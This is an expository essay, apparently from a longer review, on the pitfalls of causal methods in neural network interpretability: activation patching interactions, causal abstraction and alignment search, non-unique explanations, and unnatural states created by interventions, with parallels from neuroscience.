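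The interaction is zero if the later layers simply add M's contribution to everything else. Otherwise, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

|Interaction| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are how far M and the rest move when the prompt changes. The curvature is how sharply the output bends between the four runs.

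The choice of altered prompt therefore matters a great deal. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking the heads by corrupting and by restoring gave almost identical results (a correlation of .996). With three unrelated names on the indirect-object task, the correlation was .509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was .15. Swapping the two names instead raised it to .919 in GPT-2 small, but ranking by removal then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, because a sentence with the names swapped still contains a repeated name.

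### When removing more does less harm

Interactions among groups can be stranger still. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of whole sets of heads with activations from the altered prompts:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups' effects were additive, the effect of replacing all the heads would be 6.19. The measured effect is 3.68, so the interaction between the groups is about −2.5. Replacing all the heads also has a smaller effect than replacing the circuit alone. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the difference.

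The model normally favours the right name by a logit difference of about 3.6, so a fall of 4.75 makes it favour the wrong one. The other 118 heads are still processing the original sentence, and without the circuit, together they push the model towards the wrong answer. Replacing them as well removes that push and raises the logit difference by about 1.1, much as Sprague's second operation restored some of what the first had removed. Only heads move information from one word's position to another's, so replacing all 144 stops any information about the original names from reaching the end of the sentence.

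The same 118 heads therefore help with the task when the circuit is intact and hurt performance when it is removed, so there is no single answer to whether they contribute.

### Remedies and their cost

Removing parts in groups can reveal effects that single removals miss, but there are too many groups to test them all. A set of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 67 million for the circuit's 26 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Testing every pair among the 144 heads would take 10,296 removals and would still miss any effect that appears only when three or more heads are removed together.

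Gong and colleagues have a method that needs fewer measurements when researchers already know part of the mechanism. The researchers remove the known part and measure how much more each remaining head matters than it did before the removal. With the three name movers removed, 141 heads remain, so the search takes 284 measurements, two for each head and two that all the heads share. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model is not always enough, because a completely dormant backup can give exactly the same readings as an idle part.

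Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, worse than guessing. So the method works only if someone has already found the right heads to remove. The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit, where the method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only .12.

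Removing the name movers as a group also shows that some of the backups don't act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Others do respond to the removal. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 changes from hindering the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

Another remedy is to average over many removals. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* scores each part by its average effect across many combinations of the others. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Each part's score is the average change it makes when the parts are added in random order. If either of two rocks would break a bottle, the first one added gets the credit, so each scores one half, whereas removing them one at a time would give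 both zero. If it takes both rocks to break the bottle, the second one added gets the credit, and each again scores one half. Averaging therefore stops an investigator from dismissing redundant parts, but it can't distinguish them from parts that work only together. An exact calculation also requires all 2ⁿ combinations of n parts, so in practice researchers use a sample.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction rather than average over it. This is practical because it takes two patched runs for each component instead of one, plus an ordinary run on each prompt. They compare this to epidemiology, where researchers study interactions in their own right. One study linked drinking alcohol to more infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to less in older ones, and a single average would hide both findings. In GPT-2 small, the sign of the interaction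 partly reflected what each head does. It was negative for the name movers and the backups that resemble them, and positive for the heads that detect a repeated name and pass on the result.

Measuring the interaction is a sensible next check for a head that seems to do nothing when removed. It takes little compute, and it would have exposed L9H9 immediately. But a small interaction doesn't prove that a head works alone. L10H2's interaction was only −0.07, even though its effect grows sixfold when the name movers are removed. The calculation compares just two states of the rest of the network, all clean and all corrupted, so it can miss a head's dependence on a particular group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interactions can guide a search over combinations but can't replace one. They could interpret the interactions in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already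 worked out what its heads do, partly by removing them in groups. When a function is spread thinly over many components, each interaction will mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

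## Whether the chosen parts are the right ones

The researchers who measured interactions between attention heads assumed that heads were the right parts to measure. An experimenter who divides a system badly can get a true result about every part and still not learn how the system works.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood and that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip like a laboratory animal, with Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three behaviours.

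They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, including the 186 that stopped only one. Each of these belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that the three games use differently while they start up. A neuroscientist who found neurons like them might still announce that some were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording thought the results unlikely to carry over to other games. The 1,565 harmless transistors are no easier to interpret, because forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it would have been on throughout the test anyway.

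Engineers, by contrast, say that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. The registers and the arithmetic unit are each made of many transistors, so they don't appear in a list of what single transistors do. Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative than disabling them. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of them had anything directly to do with brightness.

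This was a crude experiment, with one part disabled at a time and a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't show that interventions in general are uninformative. To improve on it, Jonas and Kording suggest that an experimenter could control the code the chip runs, for example by making it repeat the same sum. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could also look for one.

### Parts and wholes

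In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. You change the part and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then change the behaviour of the whole and see whether the part changes. Suppose the behaviour is a rat learning its way through a maze. A brain region passes if damaging it impairs the learning and its activity changes when the rat learns. The rat's heartbeat fails the second half, since learning depends on it but hardly alters it. Sweaty paws would fail the first half, because drying them wouldn't affect what the rat learns.

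The usual objection to the second half is that nobody can change a rat's maze learning without also changing some of its brain regions directly, because the learning consists partly of what those regions do. The manipulation is fat-handed, meaning that it changes both directly, so a change in the region is no evidence that the learning acted on it.

One way to avoid this problem is to describe putting a rat in a maze as changing the *input* to its brain, since inputs can affect brain regions in the ordinary way. The two halves together then show that the region lies on a causal route from the input to the behaviour. This conclusion is useful, but it seems to me the most that the experiments support.

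Craver's test doesn't determine how to divide up the system. On the chip, an adder, half of that adder and a single transistor inside it could all pass. Millière and Buckner point out that a mechanistic explanation also has to describe how the parts interact and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can follow the suggestion of looking for an adder by using *causal abstraction*. They propose a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and test whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part. Asiaee traces the idea to theories of how causal models at different levels of detail are related, including one that Halpern published with Sander Beckers in 2019.

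Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third:

- S = x + y
- Output = S + z

The hypothesis is that the network does this too, and that its activation at some location L plays the role of S. To test it, the researcher performs an *interchange intervention*:

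1. Run the algorithm on a *source* input, such as (4, 5, 6), and note that S is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on a *base* input, such as (1, 2, 3), but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save its activation at L.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the activation at L with the saved one.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The last three steps are ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts exactly what the output should become, whereas most patching experiments measure only how much it changes.

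A single test of this kind can be weaker than it looks. In this example the source digits are each three more than the base digits, so replacing the sum of *any* two of them adds 6 to the output. A different source tells the possibilities apart:

| What L contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
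| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x only | 9 | 7 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and on the matching tests for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A probe couldn't show this, because it might detect z at L even if the network takes z from somewhere else.

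Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition, which has to hold for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

translate(network under i) = algorithm under translate(i)

For an algorithm to be an abstraction of a network, intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. The network and the algorithm can otherwise look very different. A network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer can have an abstraction with only a few arrows.

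Any such translation consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For example, an engineer describing an adder leaves out the power supply, groups transistors together and counts a range of voltages as "1". Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of values to a puzzle from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the target's crimson color caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A model with a variable for "red or not" gives the better explanation, although a model that lists every shade makes no false predictions.

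Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50 per cent.

### Searching for the parts

Until 2023, researchers usually looked for each variable in its own group of neurons, trying one group after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a network with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true:

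- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- Output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

An output above 0 means "true", and the network gets all four combinations right. We can test whether h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q with a base where p is 0 and q is 1, and a source where both are 1. If they do, replacing h₁ in the base with h₁ from the source should make the answer "true". But h₁ is 0.60 for the source and h₂ is 0.94 for the base, so the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

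The network does keep p and q separate, but along directions tilted 20 degrees from its neurons. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is now 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. For a rotation R, the new activation after a swap is

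h′ = R⁻¹(kept coordinates of Rh_base + swapped coordinates of Rh_source)

The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the method also sets some aside for activity that has no bearing on the algorithm. The search then adjusts R to make this total as small as possible:

Σ Loss(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the same swap)

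The sum runs over many choices of base and source, and the loss is large when the network assigns a low probability to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed, so training changes only how the researcher divides up the activation.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes four objects as input and outputs "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Both (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are therefore "true". The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. The search found a rotation of the first layer that gave this algorithm an accuracy of 100 per cent. Groups of whole neurons reached at most 60 per cent in a systematic search, and 73 per cent when the researchers chose the neurons closest to the learned directions. An alternative algorithm, which stores the first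 object and makes all the comparisons in the last step, scored about 50 per cent.

These scores are inflated because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same data that trained the rotation. Later studies such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) instead score the match on swaps held out of training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes another source of trial and error by having the search learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

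Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a part stores. In the adding example, L would pass every test if it stored x and y as two separate numbers and a later layer added them. Geiger and colleagues found something like this in BERT, a language model they had further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a kind of car. They found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies the other. But when they searched inside those coordinates, they found a part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent, so BERT seemed to store the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the matching task scored 51 per cent, so that network does seem to store whether two objects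 match.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which can do the task only by chance. The search failed when the networks were small, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. They took the failure in small networks as reassurance that the search can't create a behaviour from nothing, but its success in very large ones is more worrying.

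### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs.

The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds y and z first and then x, and that in an early layer each of the 1,000 inputs produces a distinct activation. A map could translate each of those activations into three numbers, x + y, z and x. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes 3, 3 and 1, and the source (4, 5, 6) becomes 9, 6 and 4. Swapping the first number gives 9, 3 and 1, which the map translates back into the activation for the input (1, 8, 3). The network then outputs 12, the sum of 9 and 3. It has passed the test for an algorithm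 that computes x + y, even though only the map computed x + y.

Some swaps require an impossible input. For example, if the source were (9, 9, 6), the sum would be 18, so with x still at 1 the second digit would have to be 17. The map must then use some other activation that leads to the right answer. The theorem assumes that every layer has an activation for each possible output, and that no layer loses the information needed to tell two inputs apart. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions roughly hold for ordinary language models, although they mention exceptions.

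A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they trained flexible maps. On the matching task, rotations had worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, but the flexible maps scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. A researcher using rotations would have concluded that the variables sit in the early layers, while one using flexible maps would have found them in every layer. The flexible maps still scored over 80 per cent in untrained networks.

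They then tested sentences like the ones about Mary and John, using Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the drink is the first or second one named. The flexible maps matched this algorithm to *untrained* models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. An untrained model can't complete the sentence, and neither can the two smallest models after training. So a flexible map can score perfectly on a network that can't do the task.

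The flexible maps did not succeed at everything. They scored about 50 per cent for the algorithm that stores the first object in the matching task, probably because the maps were too small. If the method's failures depend on the size of the map, it is a poor guide to what the network is doing.

### Limits on the map

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations again. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were near 100 per cent from the start. We would want a good method to behave as the linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. The restriction makes sense if networks store information along straight directions, but there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. The dilemma in their paper's title is that a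 researcher who allows only rotations will miss variables stored in other ways, while one who allows any map will find variables that aren't there.

Rotations can also mislead when the proposed variable is a simple sum. Suppose the first layer only stores x, y and z. Swapping the component along the direction of x + y changes the base (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), because the increase of 6 splits equally between x and y. The output is 12 again, though the network hasn't added anything yet. A variable for whether two objects match is a better test case, since no rotation of the raw inputs will isolate it.

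Testing the map on new cases is more promising, because a map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and its accuracy was low. But in their main experiments the flexible maps did well on new examples of the same kind, including in untrained networks. The new cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in some way that matters, and deciding what matters requires some idea of how the network might be cheating. (An alignment search can also exploit pathways that the network never ordinarily uses.)

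A further check is to measure how much the map can achieve by memorising, a method developed by people who train probes for a similar problem. An easy version is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size. If both networks score 100 per cent, the score gives no evidence about what training produced.

### Several explanations that all pass

Limits on the map don't guarantee that only one explanation will pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Several algorithms can compute this from simpler logical steps. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second is false. Another works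 out "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. They had an average of 536 interpretations each in which every neuron's activations were consistent with some logical step, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Méloux and colleagues tried this with just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

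As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and it would be odd to reject an otherwise good explanation because it uses one more neuron than another.

Some of these explanations needn't conflict. The same variable may really be present in two places, just as GPT-2 small has several heads that copy names. Méloux and colleagues count this as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict. But the two algorithms for "exclusive or" compute different intermediate values, so it is more troubling that both passed.

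The problem arises partly because the task provides so few tests. Apart from a little random noise, the network has only four possible inputs, compared with 1,000 for the network that adds digits. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, although it stopped falling reliably after four tasks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the extent of the problem in a language model is still unclear. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

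A researcher could also decide that uniqueness doesn't matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network both predict what it will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. This is sensible while the predictions agree, but rival explanations may predict different behavior in situations that the tests left out. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for people who want a single answer, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify every part it leaves out.

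Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that a match with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses it. They ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then compare activations. If a network's activations resemble the other network's at least as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, the two networks probably share an explanation.

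The method was calibrated on 600 networks built from six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its contents. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 models resembled one another and so did Pythia models, but the two families differed, as earlier studies of their circuits had found. If this result holds up, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one. But they have to know which parts of a model don't matter before they can alter them, so any mistakes in the circuits they start from will carry over into the results.

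### Stating the assumptions

Every method in this section depends on assumptions that researchers can't check from its score, such as how the network stores information. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state these assumptions whenever they make a causal claim, as economists routinely do. They examined 30 papers that interpret networks and reported that none had a section devoted to these assumptions. By their count, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a good score to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

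The evidence is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The two people who coded the 30 papers saw only each one's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, which can't show whether the full paper has such a section. They agreed only slightly better than chance about how much each paper disclosed (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate audit, one person searched the main text of ten papers and again found no such section, though six of the ten included a partial discussion of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random and don't claim to measure how common the problem is.

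Some of Lin and Liu's individual verdicts are also doubtful. They say that Wang and colleagues ran no test that could have counted against their circuit, but the search that showed the circuit was incomplete was such a test.

The proposal doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what justifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They consider the objections that this field is engineering rather than science, that formal rules are premature, and that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. The last is the most serious, because a sentence such as "we assume that the alignment is faithful" would satisfy a checklist without helping anyone. For an alignment search, authors could more usefully report what kinds of map the search allowed, and how well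 it did on an untrained network of the same size and on inputs unlike those it trained on.

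## When an intervention puts the system in an unnatural state

An experimenter can change a part of a system, see the output change as predicted, and still be wrong to conclude that the system normally uses that part. The intervention may have put the system in a state that it never enters by itself, and the change in output may depend on something that happens only in that state. People who experiment on brains and on neural networks disagree about how often this happens and how to recognise it.

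### Silencing and removing brain areas

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared briefly silencing a brain area with destroying it. They first trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own sequence of paw movements and repeated it very precisely. Earlier work had shown that rats keep the skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex, at least when tested five to ten days later.

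Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. This badly disrupted the rats' timing and movements, although the drug probably reached far less tissue than the earlier operations had destroyed. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat pressed the lever as well as ever. Stimulating the same area with light in five other rats also disrupted the skill.

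The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which started singing again two days later and sounded much as before. They injected the drug muscimol into Nif in five other birds, which sang soon afterward but sounded like young birds just beginning to learn, or like adults with no HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

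To find out why the results differed, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost most of Nif, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were normal again, and HVC's activity during singing had largely returned to its old pattern. Nif therefore doesn't seem to supply the song. HVC can produce it without Nif, but not immediately after losing an input it usually receives. Otchy and colleagues call such an input *permissive*, as opposed to an *instructive* one, which provides information the behaviour needs.

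The opposite interpretation is that silencing an area shows what it normally does, and that the brain compensates for permanent damage, as it seems to after injuries to the visual cortex. *Methods matter* describes a similar case, in which an animal has lasting trouble with rapid eye movements only if it loses both of the areas that can trigger them.

The rats and finches recovered their individual movements and songs without practising, which rules out relearning but not a backup that needs no practice. Nobody had identified the circuits behind the rats' skill. The evidence that the original circuit recovered is stronger for the finches, because HVC returned to its own earlier pattern. But the explanation of how HVC recovers rests mainly on a simulation in which neurons gradually adjust their sensitivity until they are as active as before.

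A sudden disturbance of Nif's signals doesn't always ruin the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, flashes of light lasting a fifth of a second, aimed at Nif's connections in HVC, left the songs of four birds unchanged. The length and strength of the disturbance probably matter. If a behaviour fails when an area is silenced, the behaviour needs that area at that moment. Showing that the area contributes information also requires checking what happens to the areas that receive its signals.

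### What to put in place of an activation

A network's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so its later layers can't adjust to a missing input the way HVC did over several days. Every ablation therefore resembles the muscimol inactivation rather than the lesion after recovery, so the choice of replacement value matters.

Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never has on real inputs. Replacing its value with an average over many inputs keeps it at its usual level. A *resampled* value comes from a run on another input, so at least the component itself is in a natural state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also mentions searching for the value that distorts the model least.

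Suppose that two components each add their activation to the output. The first is 10 on every input. The second is 1, 2 or 9, equally often. The table gives the average distance that the output moves under each kind of ablation:

| Replacement | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 4 |
| Average (10 or 4) | 0 | 3.3 |
| Resampled value | 0 | 3.6 |
| Best constant (10 or 2) | 0 | 2.7 |

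Zero ablation scores the first component two and a half times as high as the second, even though the first carries no information about the input. The other replacements all give the first component a score of 0. Their scores for the second component differ, and a researcher who discarded everything below 3 would keep it under only three of the four methods.

The alternatives to zero can also put the system in an unnatural state. If a component is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones, its average over equal numbers of each is 0, a value it never has. A resampled value may not fit with the rest of the run. An optimised constant can fall outside the component's natural range, though it does protect against exaggerating the component's importance. The most natural replacement also isn't always the most informative, as ACDC's success with zeros on one known circuit showed.

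### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

Resampling can fail because two values that are each natural may never occur together. Satchel Grant and colleagues prove a simple version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, and measure positions from its centre. One natural state is at (r, 0) and another is at (0, r). If we keep the first coordinate of the one and take the second coordinate of the other, we get (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

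√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, which is outside the disc. Rotating the coordinates, as an alignment search does, is no help with a disc because it looks the same from every angle. With enough swaps the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in real models, and found that alignment search and two other common methods all moved states away from the natural ones.

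Experiments that put a network in an unnatural state can still be useful. The state is *harmless* for many purposes if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, changing them from 3 and 1 to 5 and −1 makes no difference. The state is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during the intervention.

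Their example is a small network that reads four numbers and answers "A" if any of three neurons is active, and "B" otherwise. A neuron is active when its formula gives a number above 0:

- n₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- n₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- n₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n₂. The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no neurons. To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher might add the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A" as predicted. But the only active neuron is n₃, which no natural state activates.

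The average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is no better as a replacement. It activates none of the three neurons, so the network outputs "B".

A hidden pathway can also change behaviour without the experimenter noticing. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and an extra input that favours it. After the intervention, the network still answers "A" when the extra input is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it answers "C", although on natural states the extra input would have to exceed 1 to produce that answer. A test that used only values below 0.75 would not reveal the problem.

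Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not care which neurons produce the change.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a learned direction can activate a hidden pathway. In their simplest example, a network takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

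- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- Output = 2h₂ + h₃

The information travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, so it is *disconnected*. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is *dormant* because it is 0 on every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

| What we patch | State (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
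| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 5 in one run and 1 in the other. Patching along that direction adds 2 to each, raising the sum by 4. This moves h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output rises by 4. The patch changes the output because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output. Patching h₃ has exactly the same effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction among the neurons of layer 8 to carry the order of the two names, then another in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer 8 neurons. There are 3,072 of these neurons, but they write only 768 numbers into the stream, so at least three-quarters of the possible directions are disconnected. The table shows how far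 each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model no longer favours either name on average.

| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after removing the part that the name movers don't read. Among the neurons, removing a part of the direction that provably can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect. Replacing all the neurons' activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. In a larger model, they found directions that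 switched its answer about where a landmark is, but the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that Makelov's test would reject even h₃, the direction that really carries the information. The part of h₃ that lies along the connected direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of h₃'s full effect.

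That figure depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole direction that the connected part spans, which means restoring the vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say this would make h₃ look worse, but the output is 5, so h₃ passes. h₁ + h₂ also passes, because this network has only one connected direction and the connected part of any direction is a multiple of it. Neither version of the test can distinguish the real pathway from the supposed illusion in the example meant to explain it. GPT-2's layer has hundreds of connected directions, so the same objection doesn't invalidate the results there.

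Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network are artificial. If we describe its hidden layer with rotated coordinates, h₁ + h₂ takes over the role of h₃. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of one layer with the residual stream that bypasses them. Whether the objection succeeds there depends on whether we think those components are separate.

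Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiment on GPT-2's neurons found nothing worth explaining, because patching the direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, far less than the scores they usually get. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components often share one signal. Three components that each moved the logit difference by half of its original size would together be enough to change the answer.

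More generally, Wu and colleagues think "illusion" is the wrong word. Natural activations vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so we should expect a real representation to include some of each. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because it has a disconnected part, but it doesn't explain why a direction should have a large effect when patching the whole layer has almost none. The two sides may not disagree much, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

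### When a part outdoes the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole layer into a general check. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the other directions moves the output the opposite way.

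In Makelov's small network, the effects of the separate patches add exactly. Patching h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4, patching h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. The total is an increase of 4, the same as patching everything. In an ordinary run the first two effects always cancel, so patching only one of those directions produces a change that the other would normally cancel.

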